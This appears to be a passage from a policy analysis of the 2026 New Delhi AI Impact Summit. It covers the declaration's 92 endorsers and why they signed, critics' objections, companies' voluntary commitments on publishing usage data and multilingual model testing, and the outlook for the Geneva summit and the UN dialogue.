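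The EU had a different objection. It endorsed the declaration, DGA Group reports, but withheld support from some documents that it thought duplicated work at the United Nations. It could do this because governments endorsed some of the groups' documents separately. Singh reports that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter on access, and 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Trusted AI Commons by the end of February. Those documents contain most of the detail, but each had only about a quarter as many supporters as the declaration.

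### Ninety countries and two organisations

Vaishnaw delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he told reporters on 20 February, when he had more than 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). Governments kept joining after he released it, which explains most of the conflicting signatory totals.

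| Stage | Countries | Organisations | Total | Newly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release on 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 | |
| Shortly afterwards | 87 | 2 | 89 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February | 89 | 2 | 91 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| Final official list | 90 | 2 | 92 | Colombia |

The first row comes from Daily Sabah and the second from a list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The government announced the third total, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor rural areas. The figure in Singh's collection, "92 countries, the EU and IFAD", therefore counts the two organisations twice.

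Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, far more than the 58 that signed in Paris. They include all 27 EU members but only 12 African countries. Nigeria is the most surprising absence, since it co-chaired the inclusion group and supported the Trusted AI Commons. Of the eleven known partner countries in the working groups, it is the only one that didn't endorse the declaration. South Africa didn't endorse it either.

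### Why the United States, Britain, China and Russia could all agree

Endorsing the declaration creates no legal obligation. The EU handled it under its procedure for non-binding instruments, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in fewer than 1,000 words. The declaration commits no money, sets no deadline and requires no reporting. Its closest approach to a promise is that governments "will work to foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty", which is loose enough that a government could plausibly claim to have kept it after doing nothing for a year.

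India is willing to impose binding rules. On 10 February, the date of the revised draft, it announced domestic rules on deepfakes that require companies to take some content down within three hours, according to DGA Group.

The United States had the most obvious reason to accept this text, which refers to "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation", and doesn't create an international regulator.

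Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. Both of its objections to the Paris statement applied at least as strongly to the New Delhi text, which has nothing practical on global governance and only one general passage on security. Britain may have liked the word "secure", or it may have seen no point in refusing once the United States had agreed.

The declaration gave China's position some support by favouring open-source AI and wider access to it. DGA Group notes that Chinese laboratories dominate the supply of open models. China sent a small delegation, so endorsing the declaration was also an easy way to avoid being left out of a text about developing countries. Russia, which hadn't signed at Bletchley or Seoul, also endorsed it. It probably helped that the text respects national sovereignty and doesn't mention human rights or military AI. Ukraine, Iran and Israel endorsed it too.

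### A diplomatic success or an empty text

Singh considers the outcome a success. She argues it proved that a Global South country could set the terms of a major international discussion of technology and win broad agreement to them. All seven G7 members, China and Russia endorsed the declaration, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

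Critics think governments agreed to the text because it required nothing of them. Chandrasekhar and Ávila called its commitments to the digital commons "merely symbolic" at best. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty International said the summit had failed to secure concrete commitments against harmful uses of AI, such as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions. Amnesty argued that voluntary pledges can't replace rules that people can enforce when a system violates their rights.

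The critics' explanation is incomplete, because the Paris statement was also non-binding and the United States still refused to sign it. Governments care about wording even when it has no legal force. India found language that the United States, China and the European Union would all accept, which France had failed to do, and it kept the United States in the summit series.

The declaration has a long list of signatures, but the critics are right about its text by the standard India had set. India's background note said the summit would move "beyond aspirational frameworks" to measurable impact, yet governments say in the declaration's last sentence that they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

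The platforms it mentions could still be useful. The Global AI Impact Commons has more content than South Centre's account in May suggested. An essay by Singh and Shruti Mittal describes a working website that presents projects in a standard format, with their results and the money, staff and technology they needed. One entry is for Adalat AI, the Indian court transcription company that Modi met on 20 February. Its tool is being tested in Africa, where some courts share India's common law tradition. The summit was meant to encourage this kind of copying between countries, though the essay doesn't show that the Commons caused it. Singh and Mittal want the Commons to include failed projects too, and warn that it needs permanent staff and funding.

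### Thirteen companies and two promises

The summit's other joint text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, was for companies. It contains two voluntary promises, to publish data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

Singh counts thirteen signatories. The Asia Group names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from abroad, and BharatGen, Gnani, Sarvam and Soket from India. All four Indian companies had attended Modi's roundtable in January, which is one of the few direct links between that meeting and a summit document. No Chinese company is among the eleven, although Zhipu had signed the safety commitments in Seoul.

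On paper, the Seoul commitments could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The New Delhi commitments are about information and don't restrict any product, which makes them easier to accept and should make them easier to keep.

### Publishing data on how people use AI

Companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how their systems are used, so that governments can study AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity (Fortune, 2026). The deadline is the next AI summit, according to The Asia Group.

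In practice, a company would take a sample of conversations, remove anything that identifies the user, sort them by task and publish only the totals. A Pune shopkeeper's request for help fixing a spreadsheet would be counted as office work in India. If the company also recorded whether the chatbot did the whole task or helped with part of it, a labour ministry could start to see which jobs are changing.

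At least two signatories were publishing data on AI use before they signed. Three days earlier, Anthropic had published a study based on about a million conversations worldwide in November 2025. Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026) reports that India accounted for 5.8% of Claude use, second only to the United States. *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (Smith and Crampton, 2026) cites an earlier finding from Microsoft's AI Diffusion Report that AI use was roughly twice as high in the Global North as in the Global South. The promise was therefore easy for both companies to make, and these reports are not evidence that it changed what either company did.

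India accounts for 5.8% of Claude use, the second-largest share in the world. But it has nearly 18% of the world's people, so Indians use Claude about a third as much per person as the world average. The per-person figure is more useful to a government that wants to widen access.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a report, but it is much harder to check its figures because only the company has the conversations. Researchers can compare the figures with surveys that ask people how they use AI, or with other companies' reports. Comparing reports works only if companies use the same categories, since one company's "education" may include coding lessons that another counts as software. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, has called for standardised monitoring for similar reasons. Microsoft is also contributing to a Global AI Adoption Index at the World Bank, according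 to TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s $50B Plan to Close the Global AI Divide*, and a shared index could help.

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which grew out of the G7. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* invites reports at any time and publishes them, which at least gives outsiders one place to look. The cut-off for its next review is 1 September 2026. But the scheme began a year before the New Delhi summit and mainly covers how companies manage AI safely, so a company might describe how it collects usage data without publishing any. Brookings found that the reports were hard to compare and that the scheme needed better ways to verify them.

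The Indian signatories probably have more to do than Anthropic or Microsoft. Sachdeva found that there was still little public data on the use of the Indian companies' models in August 2026. The deadline is in 2027, so the four companies had not broken their promise.

### Testing models in more languages

The second promise addresses a problem that India's model builders know well. A chatbot can pass a medical test in English but give poor advice in Santali, and its developer may never find out without a test in Santali.

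Companies agreed to strengthen their testing across languages, cultures and real uses. Global Government Forum reports that they will work with governments on datasets, tests and expertise for under-represented languages, but that each may choose its own tools and methods. The commitment doesn't set a number of languages or a minimum score, so a company could claim to have acted on it after adding only a translated quiz in Hindi.

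*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise a "massive step forward" but warns that it could become a box-checking exercise. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one existing test, and developers often translate tests from English. A health test written for the United States might contain almost nothing about tuberculosis, which is common in India, so a Tamil translation would still measure whether a model can discuss illnesses common in the United States.

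They prefer tests that local experts help to write. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, wrote a set of tests called Samiksha with help from India's community health workers, who know what words patients use and how long an answer people will read.

This promise is easier for outsiders to check than the one on usage. A researcher with access to a model can ask it the same questions as the company did and compare the answers. However, Bhatia and colleagues point out that companies' rules often discourage independent testing, and that companies choose which researchers get access through their schemes. They want legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and regular publication of the detailed results. Without the details, a claim such as Sarvam's 90% preference rate in Indian languages is hard to assess.

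By the time of the summit, Anthropic had collected better training data in ten Indian languages and was developing tests for farming and law with Karya, an Indian data company, according to DESIblitz's *India represents one of the world's most promising opportunities*. Anthropic said it intended to publish the tests, which would let others run them on any model. The ten languages are all widely spoken, however, and make up fewer than half of the 22 in India's constitution. In Africa, Microsoft is supporting a $5.5 million programme for language data and models; better data should improve the models, but they will still need testing.

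Anthropic also has a public page listing what it does under its voluntary commitments, including those from Seoul. If all thirteen signatories kept such a page for the New Delhi commitments, with links to the data and test results, anyone could check their progress before the next summit.

### The summit in Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after. India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, met the Swiss president in New Delhi around the time Switzerland announced its plans, according to The Asia Group.

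India's influence over the Geneva summit will probably be informal, since each host sets its own agenda. But Switzerland is a sympathetic successor. It co-chaired the inclusion group and endorsed the declaration, so its officials already know the New Delhi documents. Since the companies have a deadline, India could also ask the Swiss hosts to invite the thirteen signatories to present their data and test results. The companies' promises will matter more if the hosts do this.

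The Swiss government could probably drop New Delhi's focus on development easily in Geneva, whether to return to safety or to move on to something else. The Paris statement dropped Seoul's plan for risk thresholds after only nine months. Singh, however, thinks the focus on development will be "difficult to walk back".

Tejas Bharadwaj, in the same collection, suggests that the Swiss work out what "secure" and "trustworthy" AI should mean in practice and see whether governments will agree to norms. He also suggests discussing an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models independently. He thinks there is little support for a global watchdog like the one for nuclear energy. An auditing laboratory is more realistic because it could start with a few willing countries and wouldn't need power over anyone. It could also run the language tests that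 companies now run on their own models. But it would need money and access to the models, and the New Delhi texts don't guarantee either.

DGA Group expected some safety researchers to shift much of their attention from the summits to bodies such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Stuart Russell, which was due to gather at least 1,000 people in Paris the week after the New Delhi summit. It also expected Chinese officials, but not American ones, to attend later meetings on AI safety in Singapore and Shanghai.

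### The United Nations dialogue

Geneva also hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026. The UN General Assembly created the dialogue as a forum for discussion, with no power to make rules, and the principles in the New Delhi declaration are too general to enforce. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), written in March, therefore overstated the dialogue's role when it argued that the dialogue would determine whether those principles became enforceable global standards.

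The summit could have only limited influence on the dialogue, whose subjects the General Assembly had chosen six months earlier, in August 2025. They included gaps between countries in AI capacity, the effects of AI on different languages and cultures, and open-source models. India's summit covered all of these, but governments would have discussed them in July even without it. The declaration doesn't mention the dialogue, and refers only to "existing international and other initiatives".

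Taking the New Delhi texts further at the UN would also be difficult politically. The EU had held back from some of them to avoid duplicating UN work, which is a reason to develop them at the UN. But Kratsios had singled out the UN dialogue for criticism in New Delhi, so India could lose the American support it had worked hard to get if it took the texts there.
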